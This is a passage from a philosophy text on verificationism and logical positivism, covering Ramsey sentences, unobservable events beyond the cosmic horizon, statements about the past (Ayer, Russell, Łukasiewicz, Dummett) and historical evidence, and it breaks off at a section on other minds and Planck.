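Carnap had no reason to resist Newman's conclusion. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, an edition of a lecture he gave in Santa Barbara, recounts how he reinvented Ramsey's method in the 1950s. He took the Ramsey sentence to be the whole factual content of a theory, and he was happy for the hidden things to be mathematical. An electron could be a certain distribution of charge and mass over sets of four real numbers, which the axioms connect with observable events. There are always enough numbers to supply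 the things a theory needs, so on this account a theory is observations plus mathematics.

In 1961 Carnap defined theoretical terms so that "magnetised" stands for some property that fits the theory, without settling which. In the example, nobody has stroked bar C, and it picks up filings. C is magnetised if the word stands for {A, B, C}, but not if it stands for {A, B}. Carnap was content to leave such questions open until scientists added further axioms. Gogianu concludes in *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem* that this method limits the scope of Newman's objection but does not fully answer it, because it does not pick out the particular objects a theory is about.

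Hempel's phosphorus example shows that Carnap also has to stop letting any set count as a property. If any set counts, the theory's Ramsey sentence, which begins "There are two properties such that", is true whatever the world is like, because the empty set will do for both properties. It has no members that could fail to smell of garlic or to catch fire. Someone who believes only this sentence has no reason to keep the lump away from warm air. The chemist has a reason because he thinks that lumps with these five marks are probably the same kind of stuff and will behave alike. He needs natural properties, or something like them, and neither the observations he has made so far nor mathematics can supply them.

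### Old words for new things

Newman's objection to Ramsey sentences depends on a division between observational and theoretical words, which many philosophers reject. Putnam pointed out in 1962 that people use the same words for things they can see and things they cannot. Newton, for example, used colour words in his theory that light consists of tiny particles. Lewis's definitions also start from a division of the vocabulary, but *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) notes that his O-terms were "just any old terms" people understood before the new theory, rather than specifically observational ones. Hempel also changed his mind, and Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes a 1969 lecture in which he called the account of theories he had used in 1958 "misleading in several respects".

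If physicists may keep their old words, they can write much stronger Ramsey sentences, for example that there is something *inside* the stroked bars that *causes* them to pick up filings. A conjuror's threads are not inside the bars, and an arbitrary set of bars does not cause anything, so this claim could be false even if all the filings behaved as expected. This is a good answer to Newman, but it does not help reduce theories to observations, because the old words now describe things nobody can observe.

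Carnap could insist that "inside" is two words, one for visible things and one for invisible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he would have said this about "red". But if such words were split in this way, much of physics would make no sense. Perrin could compare his grains of resin with oxygen molecules only because "weighs" means the same for a grain he could see through a microscope, a molecule he could not see at all, and the kilogram of gamboge he had started with.

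## Events that no observer could ever reach

Perrin could not see molecules because they were too small. Other things cannot be seen only because they are too far away, and some will stay out of sight however good telescopes become. These distant things are a cleaner test for positivists than molecules are, because they can be as ordinary as a ship.

### The ship and the cake

The universe is expanding, and in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. As a result, light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy today will never reach us. This happens beyond the cosmic event horizon, which is now about 16.5 billion light-years away. Astronomers can photograph galaxies that are already beyond it, because the light in the pictures left long ago, but nobody on earth will ever learn what those galaxies are like now. A flash of light sent from the earth today will cross the horizon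 in roughly 12 billion years, and a fast spaceship would cross it later.

People on earth would never see the ship cross. Its signals would become weaker and further apart, and none sent after the crossing would arrive. The crew would notice nothing, because the horizon depends on where the observer is and is not a physical barrier. They would have their own horizon, and the earth would be beyond it.

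The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has used such cases since 2008 to argue that a statement can be true or false even if nobody can ever test it. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he says that a spaceship does not blink out of existence when it travels beyond the reach of any observer. His other example is the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the sun spontaneously formed a chocolate cake, which soon fell apart. Nobody could have seen the cake, and any difference it made to the sun's light would be far too small to detect. Yudkowsky thinks the claim is false, which it could not be if it were meaningless.

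His 2008 argument about the ship starts from simplicity. The known laws of physics imply that ships do not vanish for no reason. Someone who thinks this one vanishes has to add an exception for whatever passes out of the earth's reach, and nothing in experience suggests such an exception. He also argued that the answer matters, because whether it is right to send willing colonists on a ship that will one day cross the horizon depends on whether they will go on living afterwards.

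In 2012 Yudkowsky proposed his own rule, that a meaningful claim must be about something people can find by tracing causes and effects from themselves, backwards or forwards. Someone who has seen the shipyard can reason from it to the ship, and from the ship on this side of the horizon to the ship on the other. But nobody here can observe that last step, and Yudkowsky bases it on a general law that people have checked only in places they can reach.

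### Sentences built from checkable parts

Several of Yudkowsky's readers replied that he was attacking a view the logical positivists had not held. The positivists allowed people to use logic to build statements out of verifiable parts. Suppose that one event happens here and another beyond the horizon, so that no single person could ever learn of both. If each event could be verified by someone, joining the two reports with "and" creates no problem. People also know how to recognise a cake, locate the centre of the sun and date an event, so on this view they understand the claim that a cake was there on a particular date.

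The historical evidence mostly supports these readers. In 1931 Albert Blumberg and Herbert Feigl, who introduced the movement to American philosophers, wrote that a statement can be meaningful even if the laws of nature make it impossible to verify. In *Meaning and verification* (1936), Schlick defended talk about the far side of the moon much as Yudkowsky's readers defended the cake. He argued that saying the moon has another side means that matter fills certain places, and that people already know from physics and geometry what it means for matter to fill a place.

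Ayer's criterion is harder to defend, because it concerned the future experience of a given person. The crew can verify that the ship exists by looking around, but a person on earth will never hear from them. Uebel notes that Gilbert Ryle called this requirement "verifiability-by-me" and dismissed it as early as 1936. Carnap made a related point that year, when he wrote that a scientist can use other people's observations only by hearing or reading about them. He thought this trivial, as it is in a laboratory, but at the horizon it means that the crew's observations cannot help anyone on earth.

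A stricter verificationist rejects the readers' defence. She calls a claim meaningless if replacing it with its opposite would not change what she expects to experience. She keeps the simple laws because they predict well, and since they imply that the ship goes on, she does not say that it vanishes. She denies only that there is a further question about whether it really exists. She answers Yudkowsky's appeal to simplicity by saying that a simple theory is convenient, but that its convenience is no evidence of what is out there. She would say the same about the claim that our own world really exists.

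This resembles Carnap's argument about his two geographers, but Carnap accepted the question of whether the mountain existed and objected only to asking whether it was real in some further sense. Whether there is a ship in that region is a question of the first kind, and the strict verificationist has given a reason to dismiss only the second. She also has trouble with the colonists. Her best answer is that horizons raise no special problem, since her rule also makes it meaningless to ask whether her neighbours have feelings, and she treats them well anyway. Most people will take that consequence as a reason to reject the rule.

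### Logically possible or physically possible

The positivists disagreed about what "verifiable" means, and the American pragmatist C. I. Lewis challenged them on it in *Experience and meaning* (1934). He could verify the watch on his table at will by picking it up. Nobody could then do the same for the far side of the moon, although people might some day build spaceships. He concluded that "verifiable" had two senses. In one, a claim is verifiable if we would recognise the experiences that would bear it out. In the other, we must also be able to reach those experiences, step by step, from where we stand. He thought that knowledge may require the second but that meaning requires only the first, and that it does not matter whether the experience is "mine or is yours or is nobody's". To demand more, he wrote, would be "a doctrinaire attempt to erect our ignorance as a limitation of reality".

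The ship fits his distinction exactly, because we know what it would be like to stand on its deck, but nobody who stays here can ever reach it.

Schlick agreed with C. I. Lewis and went further. For him, verification only had to be logically possible, which meant that someone could describe it without breaking the rules of the language. "The child was naked, but wore a long white nightgown" breaks those rules because of how people use "naked". "Rivers flow uphill" is false but follows them. A test could even require light to travel faster than it does. By this standard the claim about the cake is meaningful, and so is the claim about the ship, since somebody who could outrun light could go and look.

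Schlick thought that meaning could not depend on what is physically possible, because people never know the laws of nature completely and so cannot draw a sharp line around physical possibility. He was sure that he could lift a book, fairly sure about a table, doubtful about a billiard table and certain that he could not lift a car. If meaning depended on such judgments, it would also be a matter of degree, and people might have to wait for new discoveries to find out whether they had said anything meaningful. The event horizon supports his argument. Before 1998 most cosmologists did not think that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, and if it stopped speeding up, light from the ship might reach the earth after all. It would be very odd if "The ship still exists" gained or lost its meaning with every change in the evidence about the expansion.

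Schlick applied the same standard to life after death, which many people had expected a positivist to call nonsense. He could easily imagine watching his own funeral and continuing to exist without a body, so he considered the hypothesis empirical and explained how to verify it: "Wait until you die!" The claim that souls live in a heaven nobody can perceive, he said, means something only if people could at least describe a way of getting there. He also accepted that the stars would keep moving if every living thing died. Nobody would be left to check, but he held that experience does not need an owner, so a world without minds could still be "a world of possible experience". This is the weakest part of his case, because the idea of an experience that nobody has is at least as hard to understand as that of an unobserved star.

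Schlick's standard also conflicts with Einstein's view of simultaneity, although Schlick called Einstein's definition the most famous application of his own criterion and said that he wanted "to stick consistently to Einstein's position". Einstein's argument depends on a law of nature, that no signal travels faster than light. If people could send signals at unlimited speed, they could find out which distant events were simultaneous for everybody. Such signals involve no contradiction, so by Schlick's standard the absolute simultaneity that Einstein rejected is meaningful. Reichenbach noticed this in 1938 and concluded that absolute simultaneity means nothing "for our world", though it might in a world with other laws.

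Carnap thought that verification, or confirmation as he now called it, had to be physically possible. He accused Schlick of confusing the fact a sentence describes with the process of checking the sentence. He argued that "Rivers flow uphill" is meaningful because surveyors can measure which way a river flows, whether or not it could flow uphill. Carnap is right about rivers, but this does not answer Schlick, who had explicitly allowed the checking itself to break the laws of nature.

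Uebel thinks it highly unlikely that Carnap would have accepted Schlick's instructions about waiting to die. The two never debated the point in public, presumably because Schlick was murdered that year. Carnap could accept statements about the ship more easily than his demand suggests, because his 1928 criterion let people support a statement by inductive inference from what they had already experienced. People who watched the launch and know how matter behaves can infer that the ship is still there.

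### The temperature inside the sun

Reichenbach based a theory of meaning on such inferences. His main example, which Norton discusses in *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism*, was the temperature at the centre of the sun. Physicists then put it at about 40 million degrees, though the present estimate is about 15 million.

On Schlick's view, a statement about the temperature at the sun's centre is meaningful because people can imagine a long thermometer that reaches it without melting. Reichenbach thought that this is not why anyone takes the statement seriously. But if the statement is meaningful only when people could take the reading without breaking the laws of nature, it is meaningless, and so is much of physics. In practice, physicists measure how much light of each colour the sun gives off, compare it with the light of hot bodies on earth, and work out the temperature of the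 surface. From this and other observations they calculate the temperature further in. Their answer is probable but not certain.

Reichenbach therefore replaced verification with two principles based on probability. A statement has meaning if it is physically possible to determine how probable it is. Two statements have the same meaning if every possible observation makes them equally probable.

This also changes how a statement is related to its evidence. Let *A* be the statement about the sun's interior and *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub> the observations behind it. Reichenbach's positivist opponents held that

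*A* = [*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>]

so that *A* is only a short way of reporting the observations. Reichenbach objected that *A* also has consequences for how hot a body would get at any given distance from the sun. There are infinitely many such distances, and no logical deduction from what physicists have seen in their laboratories gives the temperature at any of them. *A* says more than the observations do. They make it probable, and it makes them probable in return.

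Both of Yudkowsky's examples have meaning on Reichenbach's theory, because what physicists know about matter makes it almost certain that the ship continues to exist and that no cake formed in the sun. "The ship goes on" and "The ship vanishes at the horizon" also differ in meaning under the second principle, because past observations give the first a high probability and the second a very low one. Strict verificationists say the two mean the same thing, because no observation could decide between them.

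The source of these probabilities is less clear. Reichenbach thought that a probability was a frequency in a long series of cases. Carnap, following Karl Popper, objected in 1936 that nobody had explained which other hypotheses belong in the series for a given hypothesis. This matters for the ship because every ship that anyone has kept track of was on this side of the horizon. If the series consists of ships anywhere, their record makes it very probable that this one survives, but if it consists only of ships beyond the horizon, there is no record. Choosing the first series already assumes that the horizon makes no difference. According to Uebel, Reichenbach later added "extension rules", which extend laws from things people can observe to things they cannot.

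### From here to anywhere

Defending the sentence about the cake on the ground that its parts can be checked depends on a similar extension. It assumes that words people have learned to apply here keep their meaning wherever they are used. Schlick urged caution about this with the example of a friend who asks to be taken to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. Schlick would know every word of the request but have no idea where to take him.

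The phrase "at the same time" is a more serious example, since Einstein showed that it has no definite meaning for distant events until someone says how to compare clocks. His method of comparing them does not work beyond the horizon, because it needs a flash of light to travel there and back. When cosmologists describe a galaxy beyond the horizon as it is *now*, they mean when as much time has passed there since the big bang as here, and they assume that the universe has expanded in the same way there.

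The word "ship" is easier to apply far away than "now", because the crew can take their language and measuring instruments with them. But the defence still assumes that a kind of event people observe here can happen anywhere, and that they can speak of it happening there. People make a similar assumption when they say that a sneeze of Caesar's that left no trace was like any other sneeze and, more controversially, when they say that another person's pain is like their own.

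A positivist can treat the assumption that matter behaves the same way beyond the horizon as a rule of language, as Carnap would. Then "The ship still exists" is true partly because people have decided to describe unreachable places in the same terms as reachable ones. Or he can treat the assumption as a claim about the world. Schlick's standard allows that claim, and the crew could check it. But everything people on earth have observed is equally consistent with the laws changing at the horizon, so those who stay behind can support the claim only by reasoning from places they can reach. A colonist deciding whether to board the ship would need the claim to be true, and a rule about how people on earth will describe her afterwards could not replace it.

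## Statements about the past

The crew of a ship beyond the horizon can check that it is there, but nobody can now observe Rome in 44 BC. Yet almost everyone who has heard of Julius Caesar believes that a group of senators stabbed him to death there on the Ides of March.

Hume, in *Of the component parts of our reasonings concerning cause and effect*, a section of the *Treatise*, asked why people believe accounts of past events. A reader sees letters on a page and remembers that people use them as signs of certain ideas. She infers that the writer had those ideas, either because he was there or because somebody had told him, and so on back to "those who were eye-witnesses and spectators of the event". Each step goes from an effect to its cause. Hume insisted that the reasoning must start from something the reader sees or remembers, because otherwise each inference would depend on another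 and nothing would support them all.

Later in the *Treatise* Hume worried that a chain this long should have made ancient history unbelievable by now, since each link loses some credibility. He answered that the links are all alike, so anyone who trusts one copyist has no reason to distrust the next. This isn't quite enough, because small errors add up. A better answer is that historians have several chains and can compare them. For example, they can compare the written accounts with a coin issued by Brutus, one of Caesar's killers, which shows two daggers and the date of the killing.

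Hume explained why people believe Caesar was assassinated. Positivists who connected meaning with verification also had to explain what that belief means. Anything we can still check, such as a manuscript or a coin, exists now, so "Caesar died on the Ides of March" begins to look like a sentence about manuscripts and coins.

### Caesar and the archives

In 1936 Ayer held that statements about the past are "rules for the prediction of those 'historical' experiences" that people say verify them. Bernard Williams's *Another time, another place, another person* traces this view to Ayer's requirement that a speaker be able to verify a statement on the occasion when she makes it. Statements about the future could meet this requirement, presumably because she can start waiting to see what happens. Statements about the past had to become statements about the evidence for them. On this view, a historian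 who says that Caesar died on the Ides of March is saying what she expects to find in Roman authors or on newly discovered coins. Ayer saw nothing very paradoxical in this. He suspected that people who objected were assuming that the past is somehow "objectively there", an assumption he considered metaphysical.

C. I. Lewis had taken a similar view in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929). He held that every event has effects, which are things people could later experience that would let them know about it, and that these effects together are all anyone can know of the event. Looking for the event apart from its effects would be like looking for an apple apart from all its properties. His 1934 distinction between experiences people would recognise and experiences they can actually reach suggests a better answer. People know what it would have been like to watch a past stabbing in the senate,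 although nobody can go back to see it.

The American philosopher Arthur Danto criticised both men in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). A historian who writes about Caesar's death is making a claim about Caesar, not about the archives that may have led her to it or the ones she may expect to support it. Danto also noticed that much of the language people use for present things already refers to the past. To call a mark on someone's arm a scar is to say that there was once a wound. Similarly, Brutus's coin is only a piece of stamped silver until somebody takes it to come from one of Caesar's killers, which requires already understanding what it means for Caesar to have had killers. So the positivist can't first describe the evidence and then build the past out of it.

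Ayer's 1936 view also has the odd consequence that losing evidence in a library fire changes what historians mean by their statements about the past. A soldier who saw Caesar's body, a medieval monk with one manuscript and a modern scholar with thousands of coins would each mean something different by "Caesar is dead".

Ayer gave up the view in stages. In the 1946 introduction to his book, he admitted that a historian cannot meet the conditions for observing Caesar's death, because she lives at the wrong time. But a person in London cannot meet the conditions for observing an event in Paris at that same moment either. Ayer thought that when a person lives is as much an accident as where she is, and he concluded that if distant events are observable in principle, past events are too.

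Later he held that there is no special class of statements about the past, just as there is no special class of statements about elsewhere. A fortune-teller who says that Caesar will die on the Ides, a senator who says on the day that he is dying and a historian who says that he died all make the same statement about the same event, and the speakers differ only in their position in time. In a phrase Williams quotes, tense "brings together two pieces of information which are logically distinct", namely a description of the event and the speaker's position in time relative to it. The description is verifiable because people who were there could verify it.

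This keeps the statement that Caesar sneezed at the Rubicon meaningful, since any soldier nearby could have heard him. To get this result, Ayer gave up the idea that a statement's meaning depends on what a given person will experience. Some philosophers also doubt that time is so much like space. In 1959 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior pointed out that people who say "Thank goodness that's over" after an exam are not expressing relief that it has a certain date. Ayer could reply that they are glad about their own position relative to the exam. But they had a position relative to it yesterday too, and they are glad that they no longer occupy that one. Saying this seems to require tense again.

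### A world five minutes old

Russell made the problem harder in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) by arguing that everything that makes up a memory happens at the time of remembering. He concluded that it is logically possible that everything "sprang into being five minutes ago", including people's memories of a past that never happened. He used this hypothesis, which he did not hold seriously, to show that no memory logically guarantees that the remembered event happened.

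The example of a world that began five minutes ago is very damaging to Ayer's 1936 view. The manuscripts and coins in that world would be just as they are in ours, and every prediction about them would succeed. On that view, "Caesar died in 44 BC" would therefore be true, although there would have been no Caesar and no 44 BC. Ayer would say that this objection assumes a past that is objectively there. But Russell had already explained why people assume it. He held that "my memory is true (or false) in virtue of a past event", even when what he remembered was too trivial to matter to the future.

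On Ayer's later view, Russell's five-minute hypothesis is meaningful, and it is false if anyone could have looked around ten minutes ago. This leaves open how anyone knows that it is false. Ayer (1952), in *Statements about the past*, distinguished ordinary doubts about the senses, such as those that arise in poor light, from a philosopher's doubt about whether perception ever gives knowledge of an external world. The hypothesis raises the philosopher's kind of doubt about memory. Someone who wonders whether she really locked the door can go back and try the handle, but she has no similar way to check the whole past.

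Ismael argues in *Rememberances, Mementos, and Time-Capsules* that people can compare a record with other records, but never with the event itself. She mentions the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on snapshots, notes and tattoos. She suggests that other people's memories are just tattoos in the brain, as reliable as the processes that produced them. People can check those processes only by using more records, and Ismael calls this circle both inescapable and vicious.

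Ismael points out that the laws of classical mechanics imply that a footprint could have come about only through the events that led up to it, so nobody can deny that footprints are faithful records without denying the laws. She adds that quantum mechanics does not allow this inference in general. But someone who believes that the world began five minutes ago will say that the laws did too, and physicists who reply that the laws held last year are relying on last year's notebooks, whose reliability is also in dispute.

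Norton's complaint about metaphysics applies to the five-minute story. The story is consistent, but so are a six-minute story and one in which the world began last Thursday, and experience gives us no reason to prefer any of them. This is a good reason to believe none of them, but it gives less support to the ordinary past. The experience that supports the ordinary past consists of records, and records are evidence only if most of them come from what they seem to record. That assumption has the same status as Hume's belief in the stairs.

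### When every trace has gone

People who generally trust records must still decide what to say about events that left none. Suppose that Caesar sneezed at the Rubicon, that a soldier heard it, and that the soldier died years later without mentioning it to anyone. On Ayer's 1936 view, "Caesar sneezed" now predicts nothing. On C. I. Lewis's 1929 view, nothing of the sneeze remains to be known.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz welcomed a conclusion of this kind. In 1920 he published a logic with three values, true, false and possible, which Chlastawa (2011), in *Indeterminizm Jana Łukasiewicza i jego słabości*, calls the first axiomatised system of non-classical logic. Łukasiewicz wanted the third value for statements about future events not yet determined. In his 1922 Warsaw lecture *On Determinism*, later revised, he treated the past in the same way. If the only real part of the future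 is what present causes have already determined, he argued, then the only real part of the past is what still has effects. Once a fact no longer has effects, people cannot say that it happened, only that it was possible. He found this comforting, because everyone has moments of suffering and guilt that they would like to erase from existence as well as from memory.

Łukasiewicz's view is less comforting for victims than for the people who wronged them. If a government murdered someone and then destroyed every trace of him, it would no longer be true that it had killed him. Łukasiewicz's condition, that all of an event's effects have run out, may also never be met. Under the classical laws Ismael describes, a past sneeze pushed air about, and the positions of countless molecules today still depend on it. Nobody could work back from those positions to the sneeze, but the condition requires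 that even an all-knowing mind could not. Whether effects ever run out in that way is a question for physicists, so on his view they would have to settle it before anyone could say whether it was still true that the sneeze had happened.

There is a logical reason to question whether the past is determined. Woleński (2018), in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?*, discusses a puzzle that Marcin Tkaczyk has studied, in which three claims seem to conflict: nobody can change the past, people can partly influence the future, and every proposition is either true or false. If "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" was already true yesterday, nobody can change that past fact, and so, it seems, nobody can prevent the battle. Most philosophers who respond by rejecting a claim reject one about the future. Woleński argues instead that nobody has justified the claim that every past state of affairs is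 determined.

Whether statements about the past are true or false is a separate question from whether the past is real. Presentists hold that only the present is real, while eternalists hold that all times are. In *Against Metaphysics*, Norton points out that physicists on both sides would apply the equations of general relativity in the same way. He once proposed, as a spoof, that future events are real and lose their reality as they pass through the present, like a burning fuse. He later found the idea in lists of philosophical positions under the name "shrinking block". A positivist can dismiss the dispute between presentists and eternalists for the same reasons that Carnap dismissed the one between his two geographers, who agree that a mountain exists but disagree about whether it is real. But whether Caesar sneezed is like whether the mountain exists, and a presentist and an eternalist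 can both say that he either did or did not. Łukasiewicz refused to assert even that, since in his logic "p or not p" is merely possible when p is merely possible.

### Dummett and tomorrow's truth about today

The British philosopher Michael Dummett made the most careful case against a fully determinate past in *The Reality of the Past* (1969). His anti-realist denies only that every sentence about the past must be true or false whatever the evidence. Danto's criticism does not apply to this view, because it does not claim that sentences about Caesar are really about archives. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, written for students, uses courage to illustrate the general idea. Suppose someone dies without ever having faced danger. A realist says that she was either brave or not, though nobody will ever know which. An anti-realist sees no reason to think that one or the other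 must be true.

Dummett's argument starts from what it takes to understand a sentence. People show that they understand "Look, a bird!" by agreeing when there is a bird and objecting when there is only a dog. They can respond to evidence for a statement, to evidence against it, and to a lack of evidence, but it is hard to see what they could do to show that they grasp what it is for a statement to be true beyond all evidence. Pataut's *Realism, Modality and Truths about the Past* applies this challenge to the sentence "Caesar crossed the Rubicon". According to anti-realists, nobody has shown that they know this sentence could be true without any evidence for it.

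Realists reply that people learn, from the way tenses work, what it is for a statement about the past to be true without evidence. If it is true in 1969 that Dummett is in his college room, then it will be true in 1970 that he was in his room the year before. Dummett called such a connection a truth-value link. In the guide's example, a bomb falls on Oxford in December 1969 and destroys all evidence of his movements. The link still holds, because it connects the truth of one statement with the truth of another and does not depend on evidence. So people who understand "He is in his room" and know how to change the tense seem to know what it is for "He was in his room" to be true without evidence.

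Dummett described two anti-realists who could answer this, one of whom is an anti-realist only about the past. The guide explains his view with the two princes who died in the Tower of London in the fifteenth century, supposing that either Richard III or the future Henry VII had them killed. The surviving evidence fits a history in which Richard did it and another in which Henry did. The anti-realist says that something is absolutely true only if it is true in every history that fits the evidence. It is then absolutely true that the princes died and that Richard either had them killed or did not, but it is not absolutely true that he did, or that he did not. Similarly, the anti-realist says that Caesar either sneezed or didn't, but refuses to say that one of the two is a fact. The truth-value links hold within each history.

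The other anti-realist also takes this attitude to the present. He thinks it makes no sense to suppose that something happened and left no evidence. He accepts that people destroy evidence, but he holds that anyone who is right to say so must have evidence that they did. The guide's example is Winston Smith, the hero of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose job is to falsify old newspapers. As long as Winston remembers destroying a document, his memory is evidence.

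As the guide suggests, Winston's case is harder for the anti-realist than the bomb. While he still remembers, Winston has good evidence that a colleague existed and that the Party will soon remove every trace of him, including Winston's own memory. He can therefore predict a time when it will be true that the man existed but there will be no evidence that he did. The anti-realist has to agree with Winston today and disagree with him once the traces are gone, although nobody has learned anything in between. Dummett's answer was that people always speak from some point in time and use the notion of truth they have at that point, whereas a realist tries to survey all times from outside. This makes the anti-realist consistent at every moment, but he can still contradict his earlier statements about the same event, which most people wouldn't expect of somebody telling the truth.

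### The bridges of Königsberg

Dummett was reluctant to accept his own argument. In *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, Moretti quotes Dummett's later complaint that on such a view forgotten events are "expunged, not merely from our knowledge, but from reality itself". In *Truth and the Past* (2004), Dummett tried to avoid this result without becoming a realist.

One of Dummett's arguments uses the seven bridges of Königsberg, which connected four pieces of land, each with an odd number of bridges. The mathematician Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could walk over all seven without crossing at least one of them twice. Someone who passes through a piece of land uses one bridge to arrive and another to leave, so if each bridge is crossed only once, only the places where the walk begins and ends can have an odd number. Now suppose that an observer stands at each bridge and goes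 home as soon as he has seen a walker cross it. Afterwards the observers compare notes, without giving times, and establish that the walker crossed every bridge. He must therefore have crossed some bridge twice, but nobody saw him do that, and nobody can now check. Since a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion, Dummett concluded that true statements must include those that people *could have* verified at the time.

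Moretti puts Dummett's new standard for observable events roughly like this:

S is true if and only if an observer suitably placed in space and time would observe that S.

Dummett rejected the argument that the statement "Caesar sneezed" must be true or false because an observer at the river would either have heard a sneeze or not. In his view, a claim about what someone would have observed is true only if there is a ground for it, and there may be no ground either way. To assume that there is always a definite answer is to assume, as the realist does, that the world is determinate whether or not anyone looks.

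Moretti argues that, by Dummett's standard, a statement about the past can still stop being true. In Moretti's example, someone comes home to find her parrot dead on the couch, with feathers all over the lounge and in the cat's claws. She has excellent grounds for saying that an observer would have seen the cat kill the parrot, so by Dummett's standard it is true that the cat did it. Then she clears up, the cat cleans its claws, and in time everyone forgets. Nobody now has grounds for saying what an observer would have seen, so by the same standard it is no longer true that the cat killed the parrot.

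Dummett could reply that there *was* a ground, and that this is enough. But "There was a ground" is itself a statement about the past, and its traces have disappeared along with the feathers. Likewise, if the soldier at the Rubicon heard the sneeze, then somebody verified it, but no trace remains of his hearing it either. Moretti's objection therefore seems right. He adds that Dummett could escape by imagining an observer who knows everything, but this would defeat Dummett's purpose, which was to give an account of truth for people with limited powers.

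### Looking for a baptism

Most historians and palaeontologists assume that the past was definite, and they worry about how much of it they can find out. A few philosophers have concluded from this difficulty that the past itself is in doubt. *Time will tell against antirealism about the past* (2022) discusses Dummett alongside Leon Goldstein and Derek Turner, who thought for different reasons that much of the past is unknowable. It points out that such philosophers still accept the dates that scientists give to traces. An archaeologist who dates a bone to about 600 AD by its radioactive carbon must believe that the carbon went on decaying for fourteen centuries. Someone who accepts her date already accepts a long series of past events that nobody saw, and needs a special reason to doubt others.

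The American philosopher Carol Cleland has argued since 2001 that past events usually leave more traces than we need to infer them. When a ball breaks a window, it leaves hundreds of splinters, and a handful is enough to show what happened. Someone who wanted to hide the accident would have to find nearly all of them. In 1980 a team that included Luis and Walter Alvarez reported unusually large amounts of iridium in clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare on the earth's surface but more common in asteroids. Others later found a huge buried crater in Mexico and quartz grains deformed by a violent shock. An asteroid impact accounts for all of these findings, though any one of them might have had another cause.

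Turner was less hopeful. He pointed out that physicists can experiment on electrons, but nobody can experiment on a dinosaur. Physicists' theories also often suggest how to build better detectors, while theories about fossils often explain why the evidence no longer exists. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, since skin and feathers rarely survive. But in 2010 researchers found tiny pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers, compared their shapes with those in living birds, and concluded that a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail with reddish-brown stripes. This doesn't refute Turner's general point, because many traces have been lost, but it shows how hard it is to know which ones. Adrian Currie, in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), defends optimism partly by arguing that scientists also learn about the past from models, experiments and comparisons with living things,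 so the loss of traces need not stop them.

Černín (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing and Knowledge of the Human Past*, describes how historians test their claims. In one of his cases, the historian and philosopher Murray Murphey helped to reconstruct the life of a Wyoming doctor who had given his name as both Hart and O'Hart, and his year of birth as both 1890 and 1891. Murphey's group suspected that he was the son of James O'Hart. Nebraska issued no birth certificates until 1904, but if the family was Catholic, a priest should have recorded a baptism. The nearest Catholic church in 1890 was in Plattsmouth, where the group found a baptismal certificate dated June 1890 with the parents' names.

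The group predicted a future experience in an archive, as Ayer said historians do. But they knew which archive to visit only because they had a hypothesis about a family in 1890, and the prediction would have made no sense as a rule about archives alone. Their method fits Danto's account much better than Ayer's.

If they had found nothing, how much this counted against them would have depended on how likely a record was. Timothy McGrew, whose work Černín discusses, breaks this into three questions: whether anyone would have noticed the event, whether they would have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived for a historian to find. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance *r* of finding a record if the event happened. Suppose that a historian starts out thinking the event as likely as not, and that she would find no record if it had not happened. After a failed search,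 its probability is

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

For a baptism, each of the three probabilities might be 0.9, so *r* is about 0.73 and the probability drops from 50 to about 21 per cent. Somebody would almost certainly have noticed Caesar sneeze, but the chance that this person wrote it down may be one in a thousand, and the chance that the text survived one in a hundred. Then *r* is one in a hundred thousand, and the silence of ancient authors lowers the probability by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. No chronicler mentions a great fire in Bergen, Norway, in the early thirteenth century, but archaeologists have found good evidence of it. Historians explain the gap by showing that medieval chroniclers recorded fires selectively.

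Experiments can also help test statements about the past. Since the 1920s archaeologists had agreed that certain Romano-British structures were ovens for drying grain, partly because they kept finding burnt seeds in them. Peter Reynolds built a copy and found that it could dry grain, but he came to doubt that it was an efficient or even necessary way to do so. In the late 1970s a visiting brewer told him that it would make a much better malting floor, and further tests supported this. Reynolds believed that a failed experiment proves a hypothesis wrong, while a successful one shows only that it is possible. Černín thinks this is too simple, and Reynolds did not follow it himself, since he accepted the malting floor hypothesis because of a successful experiment.

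### Dinosaurs as observables

Constructive empiricists agree with realists about dinosaurs. They count dinosaurs as observable, like Mars's moon Phobos, because anyone close enough would have seen them. A constructive empiricist who accepts palaeontology must therefore believe that dinosaurs existed, even though they died out some 66 million years ago. She may remain agnostic about bacteria, however, whether in a dinosaur's gut or in her own.

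Turner's comparison would suggest the reverse. Biologists can grow bacteria, poison them and alter their genes, while palaeontologists have only bones and a few other remains. If the aim is to believe no more than the evidence requires, it is strange to be more committed to extinct animals, which nobody can experiment on, than to bacteria. Van Fraassen can answer that his boundary is meant to mark what science aims to get right, not how good the evidence is.

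Some of the evidence about the animals also depends on things he counts as unobservable. Geologists date a dinosaur by measuring the products of radioactive decay in layers of volcanic ash above and below its bones, then calculating the age from a theory about atoms. A constructive empiricist can remain agnostic about the atoms, but she has to believe what the theory implies about how many times the earth has gone round the sun since the ash fell, because someone present throughout could have counted. But nobody was there to count, and physicists have been measuring radioactive decay for little more than a century.

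## Other minds

The nurse in the earlier example never heard Caesar sneeze, but she has heard other people sneeze, so she knows what kind of event she missed. The pain of the man in the next bed is a harder case, because every pain she has felt was her own. Positivists could defend the claim about a chocolate cake inside the sun as meaningful because people know how to recognise a cake. The same defence works for the man's pain only if "pain" means the same when the nurse applies it to him as when she applies it to herself.

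### Planck against Schlick

The German physicist Max Planck, who introduced the quantum into physics in 1900, thought this difficulty made positivism useless as a basis for science. He argued against positivism in a lecture, which Shaffer dates to 12 November 1930 in his *Introduction* to an English translation. He returned to the subject in *Is the External World Real?*, a chapter of *Where Is Science Going?* (1932).

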